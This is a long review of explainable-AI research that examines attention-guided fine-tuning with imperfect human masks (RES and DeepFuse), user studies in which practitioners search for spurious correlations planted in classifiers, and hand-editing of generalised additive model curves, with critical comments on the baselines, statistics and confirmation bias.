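DeepFuse fine-tunes with RES, a method designed for imperfect masks. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists three common problems with the masks people draw. People draw boundaries inaccurately. They often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, which leaves other relevant areas unmarked. Their masks are also binary, whereas a heatmap's values range continuously from 0 to 1.

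RES adds this loss to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}=\max\{0,\ \lVert(\hat M-H)\cdot\mathbf{1}_{H\neq0}\rVert-\alpha\}+d\left(M\cdot\mathbf{1}_{H\neq0},\ \tilde H\cdot\mathbf{1}_{H\neq0}\right)$$

$M$ is the heatmap, and $H$ is the annotation, which is 1 where a person marked the image as relevant, −1 where they marked it as irrelevant, and 0 where they marked nothing. The factor $\mathbf{1}_{H\neq0}$ removes the unmarked parts, so using a relevant area that the annotator forgot to mark adds no penalty.

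The first term compares the annotation with $\hat M$, the heatmap after a threshold has reduced its values to 1 and −1. RES does not penalize disagreement up to a tolerance $\alpha$. It sets the threshold to put as many marked pixels as possible on the correct side. Because a hard threshold provides no useful gradient for training, RES replaces it with a smooth curve.

The second term is the distance $d$ between the original heatmap and a softened annotation $\tilde H$. DeepFuse uses the RES-G version, which softens the annotation with a fixed Gaussian blur. Another version, RES-L, learns how to soften it.

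To see what blurring does, take an invented strip of five cells that runs from a person's shoulder into the background. The heatmap has the values 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The annotator marked the first two cells as relevant and the other three as irrelevant, although the person's sleeve actually extends into the third. The average absolute difference between the heatmap and an ordinary mask of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 is

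$$\frac{0+0.1+0.5+0.1+0}{5}=0.14$$

Most of this comes from the third cell, where the heatmap is arguably better than the mask. A simple blur replaces each cell with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which gives 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0. The difference is now

$$\frac{0+0.15+0.25+0.1+0}{5}=0.10$$

and the third cell contributes half as much as before. The first term is zero, since a threshold of 0.6 puts all five cells on the side that the annotator chose.

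In the RES experiments, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on 100 photographs with masks and tested it on 750 others. They trained each model five times. When the task was to label photographs male or female, with no planted star, accuracy rose from 68.35% with the prediction loss alone to 71.33% with RES-G, and IoU rose from 13.68% to 22.97%. When the task was to tell natural scenes from urban ones, accuracy rose from 93.42% to 95.91%. Three annotators rated the heatmaps from 1 to 5 and also preferred RES-G, giving it an average of 4.40 against 3.79.

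GRADIA came between the two on both tasks. With only 10 or 20 training photographs, it reduced accuracy, whereas the original GRADIA study had found that it helped most when photographs were scarcest. Gao and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to inaccurate masks, a problem that RES avoided. The two studies used different networks and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but whether masks help with very few photographs evidently depends on the setup.

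### Where the 35 points came from

Sun and colleagues compared three models. The first was the initial classifier. The second was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, by continuing training with the prediction loss and no masks. The third was fine-tuned with attention guidance, using RES-G and a participant's masks, and its figures are averages over the 12 participants.

| | Initial model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attention-guided fine-tuning | Share of the gain that ordinary fine-tuning achieved alone |
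|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 79.0% | 82.95% | 89% |
| Mean IoU | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 52% |
| Reasonable attention | 51.8% | 79.4% | 89.55% | 73% |

Accuracy rose by 35.35 percentage points in total. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 31.4 points, and adding masks and the attention loss accounted for the other 3.95. Of the 500 test images, the model classified 238 correctly at first, 395 after ordinary fine-tuning, and about 415 after attention-guided fine-tuning.

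The masks made a much larger difference to the heatmaps than to accuracy, accounting for nearly half of the rise in IoU and about a quarter of the rise in reasonable attention. The pattern was the same but more extreme in the GRADIA study, where masks added less than one point of accuracy. As in that study, the scores measured what the training had aimed to improve, and in this study no human raters scored the test heatmaps.

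Many of the remaining mistakes came with reasonable attention. The attention-guided models were wrong on about 85 test images and had unreasonable attention on about 52. Even if all 52 were mistakes, at least about 33 mistakes, or 39%, had reasonable attention. Sun and colleagues noticed that the number of mistakes with reasonable attention was the only part of the matrix that did not change, and they suggest that understanding these cases would be important for improving accuracy further.

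The DeepFuse researchers describe ordinary fine-tuning as the "state of the art", which is generous. The same setting is the baseline in the RES experiments, where both of the older attention methods that Gao and colleagues tried beat it. DeepFuse therefore outperformed continued training without explanations, which is a useful comparison but was not the best method available at the time.

### The images behind the baseline

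Participants drew their masks on the validation images, so attention-guided fine-tuning must have used those images. Sun and colleagues do not state which images ordinary fine-tuning used. The choice matters because the star means "male" in the training set and "female" in the validation set.

The baseline very probably learned from the validation images. It classified 395 test images correctly, and at most 250 of these showed men, so it must have been right on at least 145 (58%) of the 250 women, all of whom carried a star. The initial model had been right on only 22% of starred women in the validation set. More training on the original images, where every person with a star was a man, would hardly have produced this change.

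If so, the comparison is fairer in one respect, because both fine-tuned models had the same 500 additional photographs. But both would also have been trained on 250 women with stars and 250 men without, and the test set had exactly the same arrangement. A model could therefore score 100% by learning the old shortcut in reverse, using only the corner of the image and labelling it "female" whenever there was a star.

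Neither fine-tuned model relied completely on the star, since both made mistakes on about a fifth of the images. The baseline's heatmaps also moved towards people. Partial reliance on the star is much harder to rule out. Suppose a model ignores the star and correctly classifies 74% of men and 74% of women, the initial model's average accuracy without stars. It then gets 370 test images right. If the star changes its answer from "male" to "female" for just 25 women it was unsure about, the total rises to 395, exactly the baseline's score. The additional 500 photographs could also explain the improvement from 74% to 79%, and the reported results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

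The effect could have favored either of the two fine-tuned models. Masks that outline a person discourage a network from using the corner. The baseline had no such discouragement, so it may have gained more from the reversed shortcut. If so, the true advantage of attention-guided fine-tuning is larger than four points. But Heo and colleagues showed that training can move a heatmap without changing what the network uses. The advantage is only about 20 images, so a small difference in how much each model relied on the star would be enough to create it or to hide a larger one.

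Testing each photograph with and without a star would be a fairly simple way to settle this, because it would show how often the star changes the model's answer. Sun and colleagues report accuracy on photographs without stars for the initial model but not for the later ones. Separate figures for men and women would also help, because a model that had reversed the shortcut should be noticeably more accurate on photographs of women with stars.

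### One baseline or twelve

Sun and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the accuracy of the two kinds of fine-tuned model. The test counts how often a score from one group is higher than a score from the other. They report $U=0$ with 12 values in each group and $p<0.00001$. A $U$ of zero means that all 12 attention-guided models scored higher than every baseline value.

It is unclear where the 12 baseline values came from. Sun and colleagues write that they fine-tuned both the baseline and the attention-guided models after an input session, which could mean one baseline per participant. But according to the caption of their results chart, only the attention-guided figures are averages of 12 models. The baseline fine-tuning used no input from the participants, so it did not need to be repeated, and the 12 values may be a single result entered 12 times.

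That would make the $p$-value meaningless. With one baseline and 12 other models, the strongest possible result is that the baseline comes last. If there were no difference between the methods, this would happen one time in 13, which gives a one-sided $p$ of about 0.08. One unlucky baseline is also enough to make all 12 comparisons look good, because every participant's model is compared with the same baseline.

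In the RES experiments, Gao and colleagues report a spread of one percentage point around the average accuracy of their five baseline runs. If training varied as little here, a shortfall of four points would be very unusual by chance. However, their network was different and their images had no stars. A model that can learn either to recognise people or to use a reversed shortcut may well vary more from run to run.

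The limited number of test images adds a separate uncertainty. For a model with an accuracy of 82.95% on 500 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8295\times0.1705}{500}}\approx0.017$$

or 1.7 points, and for the baseline it is 1.8. If each model had faced a different set of 500 photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a gap of 3.95 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

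Both models classified the same photographs, though, so the comparison depends on the ones that exactly one model got right. Suppose an attention-guided model corrected 30 of the baseline's mistakes and made 10 new ones. The net gain of 20 images, divided by $\sqrt{30+10}$, is 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of improvement. If it corrected 80 and made 60 new ones, the net gain would be the same but only 1.7 standard errors. Sun and colleagues had the predictions needed for this calculation but did not report it.

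The RES experiments make a real benefit more plausible because they showed a three-point gain on a similar task, over five runs, with no star to complicate the comparison. However, the same research group carried out both studies, and most of the revisions that Satriani and colleagues later tried on a similar classifier made it less accurate.

### What the 12 people contributed

Even if the four-point difference is real, the participants may have contributed little to it. Attention-guided fine-tuning differed from the baseline in using both an attention loss and masks that a person had checked. Mask R-CNN had already drawn an outline for every image that needed one. Sun and colleagues did not train a model on the unchecked outlines, so there is no way to tell how much the checking helped.

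The time participants spent suggests that they changed little. They took an average of 25 minutes to sort the heatmaps for the 500 validation images and correct the unreasonable ones, or three seconds per image. The fastest participant took 12 minutes, or less than a second and a half per image. In the GRADIA study, Gao and colleagues had allowed ten seconds just to rate a heatmap. The DeepFuse participants must have accepted most of the tool's suggestions, often in bulk, as its designers intended.

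This also means that the study provides little evidence about expert judgement. Mask R-CNN already outlines people well, and the only decision in DeepFuse that required understanding the task was to mark "person" as relevant, which any sensible user would have done. The plant biologist who corrected the leaf classifier, by contrast, supplied knowledge that no ready-made detector had, and she would have had to reject any outlines of the agar that a tool suggested.

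If the manual corrections mattered, participants who spent longer on them should have ended up with better models. Their times on the first day ranged from 12 to 47 minutes, which is enough variation to look for such a relationship, but Sun and colleagues give only the average accuracy of the 12 models. Individual scores would also have helped show whether the participants' choices made a difference, since a wide spread would suggest that they did.

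All 12 participants recognised the effect of the star when they examined attention with the reasonability matrix. This was one of the main goals Sun and colleagues set for the task. The star was bright green and appeared on every woman in the validation set, where the model did worse than chance, so a developer might also have spotted it from the misclassified photographs alone. The study does not show whether heatmaps made the star easier to find, because no participant worked without them.

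Sun and colleagues say they avoided a comparative experiment because they considered the combination of tasks in DeepFuse too new to have a clear competitor, and because they wanted to learn how its many parts work together for an engineer. They instead set research questions and gathered several kinds of evidence for each, as researchers who build interactive systems often do. This is a reasonable way to learn whether engineers can use a tool and which features they value. It gives weaker support for the claim in their abstract that using DeepFuse produced a more accurate model than the state of the art, because that claim compares methods.

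### What participants thought of the method

Participants answered eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. Four questions were about DeepFuse or its approach alone, and the other four asked participants to compare it with their current practice.

| | On its own terms | Compared with current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding where the model is vulnerable | 5.92 | 6.00 |
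| Improving the model's performance | 6.08 | 5.50 |
| Adjusting heatmaps as a way of building models | 6.42 | 6.17 |
| Using heatmaps to evaluate models | 6.33 | 6.08 |

Every answer in the first column was above neutral, as were 43 of the 48 in the second. The lowest average was for improving performance over current practice, the question closest to the study's main claim. Two participants preferred their own methods and gave a 2, while the other ten gave an average of 6.2, so opinion was divided.

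In the interviews, participants also credited the tool with helping them diagnose models more often than with helping them revise models. Ten said the reasonability matrix and the IoU charts gave them a more varied or rigorous view of a model, and nine said the tool made assessing a model less work. Only four said correcting heatmaps made it easier or more intuitive to revise a model. One participant, who worked in quality assurance, pointed out that engineers outside the core team could use DeepFuse to evaluate a model even though they often have no access to its internals.

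None of the participants tried their usual methods on the classifier with the star. They compared DeepFuse with what they remembered of other projects, and they answered the questions about performance after seeing charts that showed their own model ahead of both alternatives. They could have applied several of their usual methods to this fault, such as adding altered copies of images to the training data. For example, scrambling the corner of each training photograph would have destroyed the star.

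Six of the 12 developers called adjusting the model's attention subjective and wanted clearer rules about where it should go. One noted that people exploring a model for the first time may not yet have criteria for good and bad attention. Another said the hardest part of finding a bias is making a sensible first guess about which object causes it. In this study, the right place for attention was simply the person. People would presumably disagree more about chest X-rays, which Sun and colleagues mention as a case that would need firmer guidelines.

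Five participants worried about larger datasets. Sun and colleagues agree that no one should have to look through more than a few thousand images or spend more than an hour, and they suggest showing users a sample from each group of similar images. Two participants wanted to see the effect of their corrections immediately instead of the next day. One of them was also curious about heatmaps that went from right to wrong after fine-tuning, and wanted a way to measure this. Attention can improve on average even if some heatmaps get worse, and a developer would want to know about those cases before replacing a model.

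People often behave differently when someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect), and a new tool can seem better simply because it is new. Sun and colleagues tried to limit both effects by recruiting developers who already had their own ways of fine-tuning a model and asking them to compare those with DeepFuse and give reasons. The two low ratings suggest that at least some participants felt free to disagree.

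They also argue that these effects alone cannot explain the results, because they have subjective evidence that performance improved and assessment became more efficient. This part of the defence is weak, since a novelty effect would inflate such evidence. The accuracy figures are less vulnerable, because enthusiasm could raise a model's score on 500 test images only by making a participant draw more careful masks.

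## Studies in which practitioners search for planted faults

In the DeepFuse study, each developer had to notice a fault, correct the model's attention and judge the result. If a revised model still has a fault, either the developer missed it or the repair failed. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by studying diagnosis alone. In such studies, participants say what is wrong with a model, and perhaps how they would fix it, but nobody retrains it.

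Other researchers study repair alone. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares methods for correcting models when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. A few studies cover both finding faults and repairing them. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious, which the repair method needs as input.

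### How a planted fault provides a right answer

Any trained model may have faults that nobody knows about. Researchers who give participants an ordinary model can therefore count the faults that participants report but not the ones they miss. When researchers plant a fault, they know what participants should find.

Putting a cue into the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked this with a "spurious score". They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the class $j$ associated with it, added the cue, and recorded how often the prediction changed to $j$:

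$$\text{score}=P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the cue}\mid\text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it})$$

Suppose a model estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the planted cue is a hospital tag on the pre-puberty images. If pasting the tag onto 200 X-rays from other age groups changes 180 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

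Researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of decoy datasets and deliberately buggy models, but warns that results from current evaluations might not carry over to real situations.

### Eighteen practitioners and an intern's bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked 18 machine learning practitioners to take over an image classifier from an intern who had supposedly left the company. Participants had to decide whether the model was ready for deployment and, if not, what to improve and how. Each session lasted an hour, and participants explained aloud what they were doing.

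All the participants had experience with machine learning, but six had built at most one computer vision model. Of the others, five had less than four years of experience with such models and seven had more. Balayn and colleagues recruited them through their own networks, professional social networks and recommendations from earlier participants.

The classifier recognised ten species of bird. Balayn and colleagues chose its training images so that it would learn the wrong features:

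| Species | What the model learned | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gila woodpecker | A cactus in the picture | Errors when the cactus is missing |
| Pine grosbeak | Red plumage, which only males have | Errors on the yellow females |
| Monk parakeet | The colour green and little else | Correct predictions from incomplete evidence |
| Hooded merganser | Water | Correct predictions from irrelevant evidence |

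The researchers also told participants that the intern had scraped the training images from the web, so the images the model would be used on might look different.

Participants used an interface that explained the model with saliency maps for single images and lists of the features the model used across the dataset, in words such as "cactus" or "red crown". Crowd workers had produced these words by labelling the regions that the saliency maps highlighted. The interface also had a confusion matrix, which shows how often the model mistakes each species for another, a search function, and a page listing the features that a bird expert would use.

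Participants earned one point for identifying a fault and proposing a relevant correction, or half a point for only identifying the fault. The average score was 3.5, and the best participants scored 7. Balayn and colleagues describe two-thirds of the participants as successful. Their text gives no maximum score, so the average can't be converted into a detection rate. Participants also had some help, because the researchers raised four specific failures for discussion after letting them explore freely.

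Some participants proposed precise corrections. Five suggested adding classes, for instance by separating male and female grosbeaks, because the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. Three others blamed the data processing, such as a resolution too low to show the differences between similar species.

### Experience helped some participants

Participants with experience in computer vision generally found more faults. Participants who lacked this experience and found one fault or none did not know where to start or what corrections to consider. Less experienced participants also dismissed some errors as too rare to matter. The model had labelled one lesser goldfinch a hairy woodpecker, and this error was especially hard to explain. Only two participants, both highly experienced, proposed a plausible cause.

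However, Balayn and colleagues left three of the seven most experienced participants, who found fewer than two faults, out of their plots. These three did not want to look for bugs by examining the model's features, and one was interested only in "unknown unknowns", which the interface did not cover. If the average of 3.5 also excludes them, the average for all 18 participants is between 2.9 and 3.2.

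Excluding the participants who did not accept the method makes sense for learning how people search once they do accept it. It makes less sense for estimating how much experience helps, because it removes nearly half of the most experienced group for doing badly. Some senior engineers given such a tool at work would presumably not want to use it either.

### What the explanations contributed

No participants worked without explanations, so the study can't show how many faults the explanations helped people find. The confusion matrix alone would show that the model mistakes grosbeaks for goldfinches, and the misclassified photographs would show that those grosbeaks are yellow. The expert's page gave further hints. A control group with the images, the matrix and the expert's page, but no saliency maps or feature lists, would have provided a comparison.

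Balayn and colleagues compare the sessions to earlier interviews they conducted while designing the interface. In those interviews, practitioners discussed a hypothetical model for classifying scenes, proposed less precise corrections, and mostly skipped checking their guesses. The comparison is weak evidence for an effect of explanations, because the earlier interviewees had a different task and no working model to explore.

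The explanations probably mattered most for the parakeet and the merganser. A fault that produces correct predictions doesn't show up in a confusion matrix, but a list of features that includes "water" can reveal it.

### Correct predictions made for the wrong reasons

Participants tended to overlook faults behind correct predictions. They looked for errors in the confusion matrix and, according to Balayn and colleagues, did not think of these faults until someone prompted them. However, some people came across such a fault while investigating an error, and five noticed from the feature lists that cactus or water was a strange basis for recognising birds.

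Participants in an earlier experiment relied on predictions in a similar way. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

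One model was normal and four were faulty. One faulty model had lost the learned weights of its top layer, another was trained on random labels, and a third was tested on breeds that were not in its training data. The fourth was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

Participants firmly rejected the first three faulty models, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about the model that had learned backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues tested it on images with the same pairing of breed and background, so a model that used only the background would still have named the right breed.

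The ratings also depended on the type of saliency map. With plain gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the background model. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, participants rated the background model slightly higher than the normal one (3.05 against 2.81).

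Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. This seems too harsh for the background model. A drop of more than one and a half points is substantial when the predictions give little reason for concern, and for every type of map, most participants said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But every participant saw both the maps and the dogs on substituted backgrounds, which may have looked suspicious in themselves. Again, a group that saw only images and predictions would have helped to isolate the effect of the maps.

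The maps did contain the necessary information, at least in a related test. Adebayo and colleagues trained another network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which the birds were always against the sky and the dogs always in a bamboo forest. The network scored 97% on pictures of the backgrounds alone. All 15 explanation methods they tried gave maps resembling those they expected from a network that uses the background. A person seeing such a map still has to decide whether it is a reason to reject the model.

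Adebayo and colleagues also wondered whether people would rely so heavily on predictions in a subject they did not know. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, studied such a case with 98 native English speakers, who took part online. They judged a model that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of which the model had misread. For each digit, they saw three training examples as an explanation and rated from 1 to 5 whether the prediction was correct.

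Ford and Keane randomly assigned participants to see examples that were either typical of the predicted digit or the closest matches. Participants rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average when they saw typical examples and 2.83 when they saw the closest matches. Ratings of correct predictions were almost identical (4.33 and 4.35). The choice of explanation can therefore help lay people notice errors, but only modestly. Ford and Keane did not test practitioners, and recognising a misread digit is easier than working out that a model relies on cactuses.

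### Data scientists who knew where to look

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave participants more direction. They recruited 11 data scientists, machine learning researchers and interns at a large technology company. Each participant explored a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalised additive model, whose curves they could inspect directly. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the input features.

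Kaur and colleagues had first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into the task. Four involved altering the data, and for each of these they asked a question about the affected feature:

| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
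| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

Participants noticed these four problems 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%. They did much better on the other two. Ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified examples are too few to show how to improve a model. But the first of these problems was almost stated in the question about 1994, and neither problem required participants to find anything unusual in a chart. Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems.

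The 25% is also generous because participants received credit for expressing any confusion, suspicion or need for further tests in answer to the relevant question, even if they did not work out what was wrong. They were also answering a direct question about the relationship between age and income, which nobody would have asked them in a real project.

Six people used one tool and five used the other, which was too few to compare the tools reliably. There was also no group without explanations. A data scientist who counted the ages in the dataset would have seen a large spike at 38, so ordinary checks might well have revealed more than the charts did.

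### How explanations can confirm a mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Balayn and colleagues describe one participant who decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then looked at other species, found images that seemed to support this, and stopped without working out which colours caused problems for which birds or searching for other faults.

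Balayn and colleagues mention confirmation bias only for this participant in their results, but describe it more broadly in their discussion. Some participants glanced at an explanation and misread it because it seemed to support their hypothesis. Some formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images, did not check it, and proposed a correction for a fault that the model did not have. Balayn and colleagues do not count how often this happened. Their scoring, as they describe it, had no penalty for wrong diagnoses, so someone who reported three real faults and three imaginary ones would score the same as someone who reported only the three real ones.

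Another mistake was to assume that whatever the model used for a correct prediction must be relevant. If the model correctly labels a gila woodpecker and the map highlights a cactus, someone who makes this assumption will accept the cactus as good evidence. The same person will tend to reject the features behind any wrong prediction, even sensible ones. Participants thought more carefully after the researchers warned them about this assumption.

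Kaur and colleagues saw participants explain away a visible fault. One noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and then decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data and was reassured when the result agreed with SHAP about age. But the test and SHAP both reflected the same altered data, so their agreement could not show that the data were sound.

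Kaur and colleagues followed up with an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned some to see manipulated explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important and vice versa. People who saw these explanations had less confidence in the model, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave a favourable deployment rating.

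More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This finding is from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation, but experienced participants also generally did better in the bird study. But one respondent with four years of experience saw the manipulated charts and found no red flags.

Using several kinds of explanation might help people catch their own mistakes. In the bird study, some participants who had drawn a wrong conclusion from a few saliency maps said the feature lists could have prevented it, because the lists cover the whole dataset. But the lists also misled people when a striking feature applied to very few images. Only four of the 18 participants questioned whether the lists accurately described the model, and only two asked how the software computed the saliency maps.

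### Known and unknown faults

The results for explanations are more favourable in the bird study than in the others, and one likely reason is that its participants had a better idea of what to look for. They could tell from the model's low accuracy that something was wrong. They could see which features were legitimate on the expert's page and the word "cactus" in the feature lists, and the researchers eventually pointed out specific failures. The data scientists in the census study knew which feature to examine but not what might be wrong with it. The testers who rated the dog classifiers had to work out both the feature and the fault themselves. Similarly, the 12 developers who recognised the star in the DeepFuse study had begun by discussing biased classifiers.

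The studies are also hard to compare directly because they measured different things. Balayn and colleagues gave credit for each fault found, while Adebayo and colleagues asked for an overall verdict on the model. A participant could find three faults in a model and still be unsure whether to recommend it.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) address the role of prior knowledge most directly, pointing out that explanation methods often reveal a fault only if the user already suspects it. A saliency map can show that a model uses a hospital tag only if someone looks at the map for an image with a tag and for the class that the tag predicts. TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept, tests only concepts for which someone has collected example images. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction, but they bring up tagged images only if the user starts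 from a tagged one.

To measure this without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps by their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They consider values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the hand X-rays, their results included:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
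|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Model that uses a blurred background, on blurred images, and an ideal map of the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Model that uses the tag and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model, on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

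Someone who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will probably see it highlighted, but a blurred background is much harder to confirm, even for someone who suspects it.

The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty model's maps look much like the normal model's, so the engineer would have little to notice. The other methods' maps differed more, but an engineer usually has only one model, with no normal model to compare it to, and an unusual map of an untagged hand wouldn't suggest a hospital tag.

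The last row shows that the maps could easily cause a false alarm, and an engineer who trusted them might spend days removing a dependence that the model never had. The normal model ignored the tag, but its maps resembled a map of the tag almost as closely as the faulty model's did (0.56 against 0.65 for the plain gradient). In the dog images, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal map even better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). *Feature salience* (2026), which describes experiments with watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

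*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the view that explanations fail when the fault is unknown. It proposes a different measure for this situation that can compare all types of explanation, and concludes that some may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, who rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 as in the 2020 study. They randomly chose which participants would learn in advance about possible spurious signals. Unlike the other studies of planted faults described here, this one had a control condition that showed only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

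| | No warning, normal model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, normal model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the methods led participants to reject the faulty model, and that with a warning, only TCAV did. This is correct if rejection means a median rating below 3. But even without a warning, participants rated the faulty model one point lower with explanations than with predictions alone, and the differences were statistically significant. Participants who saw influence functions were equally doubtful about the normal model, so that method was less useful than the lower ratings suggest.

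The warning did not clearly help participants tell the two models apart. With TCAV, the warning lowered the ratings of both the normal and the faulty model, but the gap between them was one point with or without it. With SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that prior knowledge matters than the comparison of saliency maps is, although medians on a five-point scale could easily hide a moderate improvement.

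These medians also combine people with very different backgrounds. Only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. An engineer warned about spurious signals might know immediately which images to inspect, but the warning may mean little to someone who has never trained a model.

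## What practitioners say and do when they edit a model

Practitioners editing an ordinary model must first decide which of its patterns are wrong, because no one has planted a fault for them to find. Experienced people can disagree about the same pattern. The clearest examples come from models simple enough for a person to read and change directly.

### Redrawing one curve

For a yes-or-no outcome, a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input feature, has the form

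$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve giving the contribution of feature $x_j$. The left side is the log odds. Software usually divides a feature such as age into bins and gives each bin one score, so the curve is really a series of steps. An editor can raise or lower any step and leave the other features' curves alone.

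In an invented example, a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay by adding a score for each feature to a constant of 1.2. One applicant spends only 1% of their income on debt, which contributes −0.3. Their credit score contributes 0.5 and the size of the loan −0.2. The total is 1.2, which gives a repayment probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.2})\approx77\%$. An editor then decides that low debt should not count against anyone and raises its score from −0.3 to 0.1. The total becomes 1.6 and the probability 83%. If the lender requires 80%, this applicant now gets the loan. The same edit raises the probability from 50% to 60% for an applicant with equally low debt but weaker credit, whose total was 0. Predictions for people with more debt stay the same.

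GAMs can be about as accurate as models that are much harder to read. On the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, Wang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.853 for a GAM that predicts death, compared with 0.850 and 0.845 for two popular methods that combine many decision trees. Some GAMs, including those in the studies below, also have terms for pairs of features, which complicates editing. For example, flattening the curve for age doesn't change any term that combines age with another feature.

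### Seven data scientists and a loan model

*Interpretability, Then What?* reports a 2022 study in which seven data scientists tried GAM Changer, the curve-editing tool, on a model of loan repayment. The researchers advertised for participants on the issue board of a software library for GAMs, and all seven had built GAMs at work. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each had a one-hour session that included an eight-minute tutorial. They thought aloud while editing and were given a list of optional edits.

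On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the tool 6.14 on average for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not compare the accuracy of participants' models. The ratings therefore show that people who already liked GAMs also liked editing them, but not that the edits improved the models.

All seven practitioners interviewed had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models, and most already had some way of removing them. One dropped features whose curves looked wrong to experts in the field. Another trained several models and chose an accurate one with the expected trends. A third had written software that automatically smoothed every curve, and said that removing small bumps had improved accuracy in deployment. At a fourth participant's company, a legal compliance team decided which features to keep.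 Redrawing a curve makes this kind of intervention easier and more visible.

### The debt-to-income curve

In the study's loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0% to 3%. It then levelled off, and fell between 8% and 40%. Five of the seven participants found the initial rise plausible, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. They did not agree on what to do about it:

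| Participant's field | What they did with the rise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Flattened it | The curve should only go in one direction, and other features, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience |
| Finance | Flattened it | The model should not punish people for having no debt |
| Finance | Kept the trend but smoothed it | Small bumps come from overfitting |
| Healthcare | Declined to raise the scores | They would need to talk to finance experts first |

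The fifth, who also worked in finance, was generally wary of editing models by hand and preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern.

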